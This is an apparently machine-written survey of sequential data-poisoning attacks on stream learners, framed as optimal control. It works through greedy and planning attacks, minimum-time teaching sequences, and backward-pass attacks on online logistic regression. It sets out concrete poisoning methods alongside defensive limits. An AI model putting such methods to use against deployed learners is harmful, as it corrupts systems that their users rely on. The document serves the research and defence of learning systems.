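# Poisoning learners that train on data streams: sequential attacks as optimal control

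## Learning from a stream, and what it means to control a learner

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a machine-learning model's training data so that training produces a model that serves the attacker's purpose. Most research has dealt with one-shot poisoning, in which the attacker alters a fixed training set once, before training starts. But many models, including some spam filters, price forecasters and recommender systems, keep training as new data arrive. In sequential poisoning, an attacker with access to those data alters one example, observes how the model changes, and chooses the next alteration accordingly. The mathematics of sequential poisoning comes largely from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system that changes over time, which engineers developed for applications such as spacecraft and chemical plants.

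### Stream learners

A stream learner is a model that changes each time a new example, or a small batch of them, arrives. Write θₜ for the model's parameters at time t (the numbers that training adjusts) and zₜ for the example that arrives then. One step of learning is a function f that turns the old model and the new example into the next model:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

The standard choice of f is online gradient descent, which goes back to Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model θ fits the example z. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner takes a small step the other way:

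θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

The learning rate η sets how far a single example can move the model. Suppose the learner only estimates an average, with loss ½(θ − z)². The gradient is θ − z, and the update becomes θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ. With η = 0.1, the learner keeps nine tenths of its old estimate and takes one tenth from the new example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses this averaging learner as a test case.

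Online gradient descent has a well-known guarantee on regret, but it does not protect against poisoning. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed model in hindsight. For convex losses and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) bounds the regret after T steps by (3/2)GD√T, where G limits the size of the gradients and D the width of the set of allowed models. Regret per step therefore goes to zero for any sequence of examples, including one chosen by an attacker. But regret compares the learner with the best model for the examples that actually arrived. If an attacker has altered those examples, the learner can have almost no regret and still end up where the attacker wanted it.

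Some large deployed models now come fairly close to this pattern. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model Composer into training signals and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction, and Cursor runs the new version through its test suites before release. A single user's data presumably influence Composer far less than they would influence the learners in the theory, which update after every example.

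### What an attacker may change, and know

In supervised learning, an example consists of features (the inputs, such as the pixels of an image) and a label (the right answer). In the experiments in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker alters the features of each example before it reaches the learner. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker who alters only the labels. This attacker moves each label from its clean value y towards a desired value y* by replacing it with y(1 − a) + y*a. A single number a can therefore specify the changes to a whole batch, which takes much less computation than finding a new perturbation for every pixel.

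For linear classifiers, the two kinds of access overlap. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that flipping the sign of both the features and the label leaves the learner's update unchanged. An attacker who can choose any features within a symmetric range can therefore get the effect of a flipped label by flipping the sign of the features instead. If the learner receives rewards instead of labels, the attacker can alter the rewards.

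An attacker can also target the order of the data, which matters only because the learner processes its data in sequence. If the averaging learner starts at θ = 0 and receives ten zeros followed by ten ones, its estimate ends at 0.65. If the same ones come first, it ends at 0.23. For gradient descent in general, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) expands the effect of one pass through the data in powers of η. The first-order term is a sum of gradients and does not depend on order. The second-order term does depend on order, because it contains η² Σ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ, summed over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. The paper's attacker, who sits somewhere in the data pipeline, tries to make this term large. In the paper's tests, reordering intact batches lowered an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 12 percentage points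 but hardly affected a news-text classifier. Moving individual examples between batches did far more damage to both.

The usual scale for an attacker's knowledge runs from white-box to black-box. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including training data and model architecture, a black-box attacker as having minimal knowledge or none, and a gray-box attacker as anything in between. With a stream, unlike a fixed training set, it also matters how much the attacker knows about data that have not arrived yet. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, its settings, any defences, and the entire stream in order, but who can change at most K examples and must keep each altered example inside a bounded "feasible set". The attacker of Zhang and colleagues knows the update rule, the starting model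 and the data so far, but neither the future examples nor the distribution that generates them. The black-box attacker of Shumailov and colleagues never looks at the model and instead trains a stand-in on the batches it observes.

Bose and colleagues place no limits on what the attacker can observe because they want a bound that holds against the worst attacker. Someone judging whether an attack is likely in practice can treat these generous assumptions as a list of what a real attacker would first have to obtain.

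### Optimal control from the beginning

Take a heated room. Its temperature is the state x, the thing that changes over time. The heater's power is the input u, the thing one gets to choose. The dynamics are the law that gives the next temperature from the present one and the power applied, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Each hour brings a running cost gₜ(xₜ, uₜ), made up of fuel and discomfort. If the temperature at the end of the night matters especially, it carries a terminal cost g_T(x_T). The number of steps T is the horizon, and it can be infinite. The optimal control problem is then

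minimise g_T(x_T) + Σ gₜ(xₜ, uₜ), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), with x₀ given and each uₜ in an allowed set Uₜ.

A solution can be a list of inputs fixed in advance or a policy, which is a rule φ that maps the current state to the next input, uₜ = φ(xₜ). When the dynamics are known and nothing is random, the two do equally well because the planner can compute every state in advance. When random events affect the state, such as someone opening a window, a policy can do better because it chooses each input based on the state that occurs.

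Dynamic programming finds the policy by working backwards. Let Vₜ(x) be the least cost still to pay from state x at time t. At the horizon, V_T(x) = g_T(x). At every earlier time,

Vₜ(x) = min over u of [ gₜ(x, u) + Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u)) ].

The best input achieves this minimum, so choosing it requires considering both the immediate cost and the future costs from the state it leads to. Pontryagin's principle, another classical tool, gives conditions that any optimal path must satisfy.

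### Poisoning in the terms of control

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018), a short paper outlining a research program, proposed the general form of this translation. The learner is the system under control, the poisoned data are the inputs, and the costs represent the attacker's two goals, to do harm and to be hard to detect.

| Control | Sequential poisoning | One-shot poisoning |
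|---|---|---|
| State | The current model, often together with the incoming clean example | The model |
| Input | The altered example at time t | The whole altered training set |
| Allowed inputs | Examples the attacker is able to send | Training sets the attacker is able to produce |
| Dynamics | One learning step | The complete training algorithm |
| Running cost | Perturbation cost, plus harm cost if the models along the way matter | Distance between the altered and the clean training set |
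| Terminal cost | Harm cost of the final model | Harm cost of the trained model |
| Horizon | Length of the stream, or infinite | 1 |

The perturbation cost measures how much the attacker changes an example, usually as its distance from the clean one. The harm cost, which Zhang and colleagues call the "nefarious cost", measures how far the model still is from what the attacker wants. Often it is the distance to a target model, a set of parameters the attacker has chosen. It can also decrease with distance from a good model, or depend on how badly the learner behaves on a few chosen inputs, as when planting a backdoor. A weight λ sets the relative importance of harm and perturbation. The attacker chooses λ, and the theory doesn't fix its value, so the numerical cost of an attack is meaningful only in comparison with another attack that uses the same weight.

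Whether the harm is a terminal cost or a running cost depends on how people use the model. In Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online setting, people use only the final classifier, so the harm is a terminal cost. In their fully online setting, people use every intermediate classifier, so the harm is spread over the running costs. For streams without an end, Zhang and colleagues multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite, while Bose and colleagues take the long-run average.

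One-shot poisoning fits the same scheme with T = 1. The attacker chooses the complete training set u₀, and g₀(u₀) penalises its distance from the clean set. Training then produces θ₁ = f(u₀), and g₁(θ₁) penalises any shortfall in the harm the attacker wants. Here f is itself an optimisation, since training a support vector machine, for instance, means minimising a loss over the whole training set. The attacker therefore solves one minimisation nested inside another, the two-level problem that earlier work on poisoning had already studied. Zhu calls this case degenerate, and the workshop slides *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhu, 2019) quote Steve Wright's remark that "One-step control is not control". Control theory has little to offer until there are several steps, when altering one example changes what later alterations can achieve.

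### One learner, two attackers

The averaging learner with η = 0.1 is small enough to solve by hand. Its update under attack is

θₜ₊₁ = 0.9θₜ + 0.1uₜ.

All clean examples are 0, and the attacker wants the estimate at 1. The cost of each step is u² + 10(θ − 1)². The first term is the perturbation cost, the squared distance between u and the clean example 0, and the second is the harm cost, with weight 10. If the attacker does nothing, the estimate stays at 0 and the cost is 10 per step.

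Now consider a greedy attack, one that optimises only the current step or at most the next one. The distinction between "current" and "next" is less fussy than it sounds. The altered example cannot affect θₜ, which already exists when the attacker chooses uₜ, so an attacker who minimises the cost of the present step alone picks u = 0 and achieves nothing. Margiotta and colleagues include the following training step in their greedy objective for exactly this reason. In the example, the greedy attacker minimises

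u² + 10(0.9θ + 0.1u − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = (1 − 0.9θ)/1.1. The estimate rises and settles at 0.5, where θ = u, and never covers the remaining half of the distance to the target. Each step there adds 2.75 to the attacker's objective, with 0.25 from perturbation and 2.5 from harm.

An attacker who minimises the long-run average cost does better. Over a long run, the average estimate equals the average input, m, because the learner only averages its inputs. The cost is convex, so fluctuations around m can only increase it, and the lowest achievable cost is the minimum of m² + 10(m − 1)². This minimum is at m = 10/11, where the cost is also 10/11, or about 0.91 per step. That is a third of the greedy attacker's cost against the same learner and with the same cost function.

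The greedy attacker underestimates the benefit of u because it looks only one step ahead. One unit of u moves the next estimate by 0.1, of which 0.09 remains after another step, then 0.081, and so on, and these effects add up to 1. The greedy attacker counts only the first 0.1, so it uses too little u. The error grows as the learning rate falls. For a general learning rate η, the greedy attack settles at 10η/(1 + 10η), which for η = 0.01 is only 0.09, at a cost of about 8.3 per step. The long-run attacker still reaches 10/11, though more slowly, so a small learning rate defeats only the greedy attacker in this example.

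The patient attacker accepts higher costs at first in exchange for lower costs later. Many policies have the same long-run average cost, because an average over an endless run ignores any finite stretch at the start. Dynamic programming picks the one with the smallest total excess over that average, which is approximately u = 2.67 − 1.94θ. Its first altered example is 2.67, far beyond the target, and the first step has a cost of 17.1, compared with 10 for doing nothing and 10.8 for the greedy attack. After five steps the patient attacker's total cost is still slightly higher than the greedy attacker's (40.2 against 39.6). After six it is lower, and the gap widens from then on. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in 2019 on real data, with learners at η = 0.01. Their planning attackers had high costs in the early rounds and low ones later, whereas the greedy attack did only slightly better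 than no attack on each of ten data sets.

By contrast, Margiotta and colleagues later found that greedy attacks do about as well as the best possible ones. The two results are compatible because Margiotta and colleagues put an adjustable weight on the next step's harm and tune it on simulated runs. In the scalar example, multiplying that harm by 10 makes the greedy attack settle at 10/11 too. A well-chosen weight compensates for the future effects that a greedy attack leaves out, but choosing it requires looking at the long run.

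The "best possible" attack in such comparisons is a clairvoyant attack, which the attacker computes with knowledge of all future clean data. Hardly any real attacker has this knowledge. Researchers use the clairvoyant attack as a best case for the attacker, to measure how much a realistic one loses by not knowing what comes next. In the scalar example, every clean example is 0, so the planner is already clairvoyant. When the stream is random, the attacker has to plan with estimates of the future data and revise the plan at each step, a procedure known as model predictive control.

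The example also overstates the attacker's power, but this is easy to correct. If a filter rejects any value above 1, the attacker cannot open with 2.67, but it can still reach 10/11, and the long-run cost is the same. Limited access weakens the attacker much more. Bose and colleagues let the attacker supply each example only with some probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and no value may exceed 1, the average estimate cannot rise above 0.1 in the long run under any policy.

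### Limits of the control view

Zhu acknowledges that writing an attack as a control problem does not solve it. The scalar case is easy to solve because its dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, and control theory has a complete solution for that combination. Adding features is enough to make the dynamics nonlinear. In ordinary linear regression with weights w, the online update is w − η(xᵀw − y)x, where the attacker's choice of x multiplies both the state and itself. Zhang and colleagues regard the dynamics as nonlinear in every case of practical interest. For such systems, the attacker usually has to use numerical approximations, which are not guaranteed to find the optimum.

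An attacker may also not know f. The attacker can then use methods from control theory, either robust control, which plans for the worst-case dynamics, or reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error. Trial and error requires access to the learner or a good copy of it, and on a live system each trial is an altered example that someone may notice.

The framework also restricts the objective because, as Zhu notes, it assumes that the costs of actions add up over the steps. But a monitor may react to the single largest change, or to a long run of small changes in one direction, and neither is a sum of per-step costs. Adding the monitor's running tally to the state often fixes this, but it makes the state larger and requires the attacker to know what the monitor computes.

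For defence, the most important limitation of this setting is that the learner cannot adapt to the attacker, who optimises against a fixed update rule. Zhu acknowledged in 2018 that the setting was "largely non-game theoretic" and suggested, as a generic defence, limiting how much control the data give an adversary over the learner. Later work has begun to model the defender's choices as well. Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings to balance its ordinary performance against a bound on the effect of the worst attack. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) sets up a zero-sum game over a sequence of tasks, in which the defender decides how strongly to hold the model near its previous parameters and the attacker decides how to perturb the new data. Its first theorem shows that if the attacker can poison a constant fraction of the tasks, and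 can either shift the data systematically or add noise without limit, there are problems on which no defence of this family can guarantee that the model converges.

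## The shortest training sequence that reaches a target model

The attacker of the averaging learner had to weigh harm against effort. Minimum-time control has no such trade-off. The goal is to move a learner from its present model to a chosen one with as few examples as possible, assuming that someone writes every example in the stream. This problem comes from machine teaching, the study of how to pick training data that lead a learner to a given model. A teacher and an attacker can use the same mathematics because only their target models differ.

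*An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) studies this problem for linear regression trained by online gradient descent. As before, an example with features x and label y changes the weights from w to w − η(wᵀx − y)x, where wᵀx is the model's prediction.

The controller is given the starting weights w₀, the learning rate and the update rule. It may send any features of length at most Rₓ and any label between −R_y and R_y. Its goal is to make the weights equal the target w* in the smallest number of steps T.

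The limits make this difficult. Suppose η = 0.01, the start is (2, 0) and the target is (0, 1). With no limit on the label, one example is enough. Its features have length 1 and point from the start towards the target, and its label is about 222. With both limits set to 1, the shortest sequence that Lessard and colleagues found has 148 examples.

### Three ways to search for the optimum

The theory is easier in continuous time. When η is small, the weights move almost smoothly, with velocity ẇ = (y − wᵀx)x, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps.

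Dynamic programming works with V(w), the least time needed to get from model w to the target. Along a best path, V falls by exactly one unit per unit of time, and no example can make it fall faster. So the minimum of ∇V(w)ᵀẇ + 1 over all permitted examples is zero, which is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Its solution gives a policy, the best example for every possible model. But solving it requires covering the whole space of models, and for ten weights, a grid with 100 values per weight has 10²⁰ points.

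Pontryagin's principle follows a single path instead. It adds a second vector p, the co-state, which changes along with the model. The co-state is the gradient of V at the current model, so it measures how much longer the remaining training would take after a small change to the model. The best example at each moment is the one that moves the model fastest against p. Because p has its own equation of motion, we don't need to compute V anywhere else.

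The initial value of p is unknown. The shooting method is to guess it, follow the equations forward, check where the path ends and correct the guess. A path that reaches the target may still not be the fastest, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Lessard and colleagues found two paths between (−2, 1) and (1, 0) that satisfy all the conditions but take different times.

Direct methods skip most of this theory and use a general-purpose solver. For a fixed T, the solver searches for T examples within the limits that bring the learner to w*, and a binary search finds the smallest T for which it succeeds. This works on the real, step-by-step learner, but the problem is not convex, so a solver's failure to find a sequence of 147 examples does not prove that none exists.

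### The conditions for linear regression

For this learner, Pontryagin's conditions are short:

- ẇ = (y − wᵀx)x
- ṗ = (pᵀx)x
- at each moment, x and y minimise (y − wᵀx)(pᵀx), and the minimum equals −1.

The product in the last line is the rate at which the remaining time changes, which is why it has to equal −1.

The product is linear in y, so its minimum lies at one of the two label limits. Flipping the signs of both x and y changes nothing, so the controller can always use the label R_y. The same holds exactly for the step-by-step learner. Given any permitted example (x, y), one looks for a number a such that features ax with label R_y produce the same update. That requires

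g(a) = (wᵀx)a² − R_y a + y − wᵀx = 0.

At a = −1, g equals R_y + y, which is never negative, and at a = 1 it equals y − R_y, which is never positive. So g is zero for some a from −1 to 1, and the new features are at most as long as the old ones. An attacker who cannot change the labels therefore loses nothing if every label is at one of the limits, as with labels of ±1. This extends Wang and Chaudhuri's observation about flipped signs to every label between the limits.

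The remaining choice, x, depends on how the model and the co-state lie relative to each other. Lessard and colleagues distinguish five regimes.

| Regime | Position of w and p | Best features x | Motion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | w is at the origin | Full length, opposite to p | Leaves the origin and enters III |
| II | Same direction | Full length, opposite to w | Straight to the origin, then I |
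| III | Opposite directions, w no longer than R_y/(2Rₓ) | Full length, along w | Straight outwards, then IV |
| IV | Opposite directions, w longer than that | Any permitted x with wᵀx = R_y/2 | Squared length grows at the rate R_y²/2; never leaves IV |
| V | Not on one line | Full length, in the plane of w and p | Usually curved; never leaves V |

Regime V is the general case. There the search for x reduces to finding a single angle, which a computer does easily.

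The plane in regime V leads to the paper's main theorem. Any component of x outside the plane of w and p uses up permitted length without changing wᵀx or pᵀx. The in-plane component perpendicular to w enters the product linearly, so increasing it in the right direction always helps. The best x therefore has the maximum permitted length and lies entirely in the plane. Since ẇ and ṗ are both multiples of x, the model and the co-state stay in the plane too. Regimes I to III produce straight lines. In regime IV many choices of x are equally good, and the proof constructs a path that turns as sharply as the limits allow and then heads straight outwards, again within one plane.

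However many weights the model has, some optimal path lies in a plane through the origin, the start and the target. Steering a regression with a million weights is therefore no harder than steering one with two. The proof is for continuous time, but Lessard and colleagues use the same reduction in their step-by-step search.

### How much planning saves

Lessard and colleagues compared their sequences with two simple rules. The greedy rule, from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, picks the example that brings the next model closest to the target. The straight-line rule moves the model directly towards the target, as far as the limits allow at each step. With η = 0.01 and both limits at 1, the numbers of steps were:

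| Start | Target | Optimal control | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (16, 0) | (0, 8) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The paper lists these tasks in the opposite direction, from (0, 1) to (2, 0) up to (0, 8) to (16, 0). That must be a mistake, because the step counts fit only the directions shown here. Under these limits, one example can raise the squared length of w by at most 0.00503, so going from length 1 to length 2 takes at least 597 steps, but the published count is 148. Working out the straight-line rule by hand for the directions in the table gives about 161 steps for the first task and about 2,849 for the last, which matches the published counts.

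The same asymmetry explains why the greedy rule does so badly. The reachable set contains the models that the learner can reach in one step from a model w at distance r from the origin. To push the model inwards, the controller sends features that point against w. The prediction is then negative while the label is 1, so the error is large and the model moves by up to η(1 + r). To push it outwards, the controller has to send features that point along w, which bring the prediction closer to the label and shrink the error. Once r exceeds ½, the outward step is at most η/(4r). At r = 1 the model can move eight times as far inwards as outwards in one step, and at r = 8 it can move 288 times as far. Lessard and colleagues call the outward side of the reachable set the compressed direction.

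The greedy rule chooses each step to reduce the distance to the target as much as possible, which pulls the model too close to the origin. The model then has to regain the lost length in the compressed direction. In the last task the target has squared length 64, and 10,000 steps add only about 50 to the model's squared length. The straight-line path also falls below the target's length, though by less, and spends roughly 2,500 of its 2,849 steps regaining it. The optimal path cannot fall far below the target's length, because its 346 steps could add less than 2 to the squared length. It follows an arc and loses length only as needed.

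Lessard and colleagues write that the gap grows exponentially as the tasks get larger, but in the table, each doubling of the distances multiplies the greedy count by a factor that approaches four, so the count grows roughly with the square of the distances. The gap is much smaller on tasks with less length to regain. For the target (1, 0) and three starts, the optimal sequences had 151, 153 and 259 steps, and the greedy ones had 219, 241 and 310.

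The greedy attack on the averaging learner failed for a different reason, its short horizon, which Margiotta and colleagues' tuning made up for.

The continuous-time solution also gives a quick estimate of the number of steps. If the best path takes time t_f, the learner should need about T = t_f/η examples. For the target (1, 0), the published results allow a check:

| Start | t_f | η = 0.4: estimate, found | η = 0.02: estimate, found | η = 0.001: estimate, found |
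|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.52 | 3.8, 3 | 76, 75 | 1,520, 1,499 |
| (0, 2.5) | 1.53 | 3.8, 5 | 76.5, 76 | 1,530, 1,519 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.59 | 6.5, 6 | 129.5, 128 | 2,590, 2,570 |

At the two smaller learning rates, the estimate is within 1.5%. At 0.4 it is only a rough guide, as expected when the learner reaches the target in a handful of steps. The estimate is also quick to compute. On a laptop in 2018, the continuous solution took two to four seconds at every learning rate, while the step-by-step search at η = 0.001 took between 53 seconds and more than five minutes.

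### What this means for an attacker

No attacker who faces the same limits can reach the target model in fewer examples than the true minimum T. This includes an attacker who controls only part of the stream, provided that the clean examples obey the limits too. But T counts all the examples in the stream, not just the altered ones. If the clean data happen to push the model towards the target, the attacker may need to alter very few of them.

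For the reason given above, the numerical results do not prove a minimum number of steps, but the limit on how fast w can grow in length does. At small learning rates, adding D to the squared length of w takes at least about 2D/(ηR_y²) steps. Halving the range of accepted labels therefore makes this kind of attack take four times as long, whereas clipping the features does little to slow it. A narrower range also discards honest labels outside it, and it gives no such protection against attacks that shrink the model.

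Minimum-time control leaves out three things that matter to a real attacker. The first is the risk of detection. Every permitted example counts as one step, however odd it looks, and the optimal sequences look very odd. They use the same extreme label throughout, and in the inputs that Lessard and colleagues plot, every feature vector has the maximum length. Those vectors also lie in a single plane, so even a crude filter could detect the pattern.

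The formulation also doesn't account for clean examples that arrive between the attacker's examples and pull the model off the path. Pontryagin's principle and the direct methods both produce a fixed list of examples, not an attack policy that uses feedback from the learner. Lessard and colleagues point out that even small numerical errors accumulate when an attacker plays back such a list, so the learner drifts away from the planned path. They suggest computing the path in advance and using model predictive control to stay close to it, as other researchers had done with miniature race cars, but leave this to future work.

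*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) uses deep reinforcement learning to learn a policy, a rule that picks the next reward based on the learner's current state. It keeps the minimum-time objective, with a penalty of 1 for every step until the learner has acquired the target behaviour.

### Iterative teaching, from the greedy rule to 2026

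The greedy rule came out of a line of work called iterative machine teaching, in which a teacher watches the learner and picks one example at a time. Liu and colleagues mentioned attackers from the start. One of their two motivating cases is someone who feeds fake clicks to an online recommender system and watches how it responds. Their rule rests on an exact expansion of the distance to the target after one step:

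‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² + η²‖∇ℓ‖² − 2η(wₜ − w*)ᵀ∇ℓ.

They call ‖∇ℓ‖² the difficulty of an example and (wₜ − w*)ᵀ∇ℓ its usefulness. The teacher wants useful examples that are not too difficult, and usefulness matters more as the learning rate falls. For suitable loss functions, they prove that a teacher who can write any example within a length limit gets within ε of the target in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The greedy attack above took 10,581 steps because its label limit slows the outward part of the path, whereas the regression case of the theorem puts no limit on the labels.

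Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, let the teacher write only the labels, while the features arrive at random. For linear regression the greedy label has a closed form:

y = (1 − λ)wᵀx + λw*ᵀx, with λ = 1/(η‖x‖²).

With η = 0.01 and features of length 1, λ is 100, so the label overshoots the target model's prediction by 99 times the gap between the two models' predictions. According to the paper, greedy selection can be far from optimal, but the 2018 control approach yields no practical teaching policy.

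Planning the exact sequence quickly becomes infeasible for neural networks. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) had 10,000 training steps to teach a small network to pronounce English words. They optimised two probability distributions over the vocabulary instead of choosing 10,000 words in order. One distribution was for the start of training and the other for the end, with a gradual blend between them. Networks trained on the resulting sequences generalised better than those trained on random sequences or sequences based on word frequency.

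Most recent work on larger networks has kept the greedy rule. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023) extended it from weight vectors to functions, so the teacher no longer needs a target set of weights. In practice, the rule picks the examples on which the network's output is furthest from the right answer. *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) used it to cut the training time of graph networks by 31 to 47%. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported reductions of 13% for fine-tuning three older language models with about 7 billion parameters and 21% for training a vision model from scratch. Both papers measure these gains against ordinary training and neither computes an optimal sequence, so nobody knows how far the greedy rule falls short of the optimum for such networks.

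*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also uses the co-state, at a larger scale. The method trains a small language model, then computes the co-state backwards from the last training step to the first. An example scores highly if its gradients line up with the co-state over the whole run. A second small model learned to predict these scores and was used to filter a large web corpus. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered corpus learned about twice as fast. Each example has one fixed weight for the whole run, so the method selects examples but not when they are used. The equations also allow a harmful goal, although an attacker would need control over the selection of the corpus.

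Other researchers have made planning tractable by shrinking the state. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, showed that when the inputs have very many dimensions, a few summary numbers describe the training of certain simple networks, and they applied Pontryagin's principle and direct methods to those numbers. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, used the same approach to choose which incoming examples are worth paying to label when training a linear classifier. They needed only two numbers, the squared length of the weights and their overlap with the true weights. These play much the same role as the two coordinates in the plane of Lessard and colleagues, but they come from averaging over random data.

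Planning also beat the step-by-step rule in this setting. With a fixed labelling budget, the step-by-step rule used many labels at the start and ran out before training ended, while the planned schedule was selective from the start and ended with a lower error. As in 2018, the optimisation was not convex, so even the planned schedules may not be optimal.

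## Attacking online gradient descent when the whole stream is known

Minimum-time control assumes that the attacker writes every example. More often the stream already exists and the attacker can change only part of it, and must also choose which examples to change. Burkard and Lagesse (2017) examined an early case in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*. The attacker wants a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, to misclassify one chosen input. The paper also proposes a metric for detecting such an attack in progress.

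A year later, Wang and Chaudhuri treated the problem as an optimisation over the whole stream. The learner is a linear classifier with weights w that predicts the sign of wᵀx and trains by online gradient descent. As before, the attacker knows the whole stream and may change at most K of its T examples, and here must keep every feature between −1 and 1. The function f(w) measures the harm done by a classifier w, in this case its error rate. The semi-online attacker maximises f(w_T), and the fully online attacker maximises the sum f(w₁) + … + f(w_T).

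There is no perturbation cost. Within the allowed range, a large change to an example costs the attacker no more than a small one.

### The effect of one example on the final model

In the averaging learner, the effect of an altered example shrinks by the same fraction at every later step. In general, the shrinking factor is a matrix that depends on the later examples. Let Aₜ = ∂wₜ₊₁/∂wₜ describe how a small change to the model at time t carries over to the next model, and let Bₜ = ∂wₜ₊₁/∂xₜ describe how a small change to the features moves the next model. If F is a smooth stand-in for f, the chain rule gives

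∂F(w_T)/∂xᵢ = ∇F(w_T)ᵀ A_T₋₁ A_T₋₂ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₂ Aᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ

Working this out separately for every example would take about T²/2 multiplications of a vector by a matrix, or 80,000 for a stream of 400. But neighbouring examples share almost all of their factors, so a single backward pass is enough:

- start with p_T = ∇F(w_T)
- at each earlier step, set pₜᵀ = pₜ₊₁ᵀ Aₜ
- the gradient for example t is pₜ₊₁ᵀ Bₜ

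Each step takes on the order of d² operations for d features, so all the gradients together take O(Td²).

The vector pₜ is the gradient of the attacker's final objective with respect to the model at time t, which makes it a discrete version of the co-state. The attacker starts from an actual stream, runs the learner forward to get w_T, and computes p_T directly, so this time there is no initial value to guess. The attacker then uses the backward pass to improve each example slightly, and repeats the procedure. This finds a local optimum, which may not be the best attack.

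For the fully online objective, the only change is that pₜᵀ = ∇F(wₜ)ᵀ + pₜ₊₁ᵀ Aₜ, and the computation still takes one pass. To save time, Wang and Chaudhuri counted the harm only at every tenth model.

### The matrices for logistic regression

The victim in the experiments is logistic regression. Its loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m = y wᵀx is positive when the classifier is right. A regulariser (c/2)‖w‖² pulls the weights towards zero. One update is then

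wₜ₊₁ = (1 − cηₜ)wₜ + ηₜ yₜxₜ/(1 + eᵐ)

Differentiating 1/(1 + eᵐ) with respect to m gives −s, where s = eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ)² is never more than ¼. Since y² = 1, the two matrices are

Aₜ = (1 − cηₜ)I − ηₜ s xₜxₜᵀ

Bₜ = ηₜ [ yₜ I/(1 + eᵐ) − s xₜwₜᵀ ]

The first term of Aₜ comes from the regulariser and shrinks the effect of an altered example equally in every direction. The second term shrinks it further along the features of the later example, so the effect fades faster when later examples resemble the altered one. Multiplying a vector by either matrix takes about d operations, because each matrix is a multiple of the identity plus an outer product of two vectors. The whole pass therefore takes O(Td) operations for this learner.

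The first factor of Aₜ is printed in the paper as 1 − 2cηₜ. That would be right for a regulariser c‖w‖², but the regulariser in the paper is (c/2)‖w‖². The slip affects the estimates of which examples matter most.

### Label inversion

The error rate f has no useful gradient, because a small change to w usually changes no predictions. The attacker could instead maximize the logistic loss on a validation set, but this loss is steepest on examples that the classifier already gets badly wrong, so the attack would mainly raise the loss on those examples rather than cause new errors. Wang and Chaudhuri found that this objective also has local maxima at classifiers that give every input the same label.

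Their remedy is label inversion. The attacker flips every label in the validation set and minimises the logistic loss on the flipped set, which pushes the learner towards the opposite classifier. In terms of the true labels, this loss is log(1 + eᵐ), which is steep where the classifier is still right and almost flat where it is already wrong. Most of the gradient therefore comes from examples that are still classified correctly.

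### Choosing the positions

An attacker who changes K = 40 examples in a stream of T = 400 has about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose which ones. Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts instead of searching them all.

The Incremental attack computes the gradient for every example, takes one small step on the example with the largest gradient, and repeats. It stops when it has used its K examples or reached its iteration limit. It is slow because each backward pass improves only one example, and it can get stuck in a local optimum.

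The Interval attack changes K consecutive examples. It slides a window along the stream, optimises all K examples together at each position, and keeps the window that does the most harm.

Teach-and-Reinforce uses a fraction α of its budget on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream. With K = 40 and α = 0.5, it changes the first 20 examples and then every 19th. The attacker tries α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best. None of these patterns concentrates on the end of the stream, so the method is at a disadvantage when late examples matter most.

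### What the experiments found

Wang and Chaudhuri used four data sets: a synthetic mixture of two-dimensional Gaussians, handwritten digits (1 against 7, from MNIST), clothing images (sandals against boots, from Fashion-MNIST), and spam emails. They reduced the images to 50 features. Each stream had 400 examples, and the attacker had 200 more for validation. The results are averages over eight runs. The learner started from a classifier trained offline on separate data and reached more than 90% accuracy on every clean stream.

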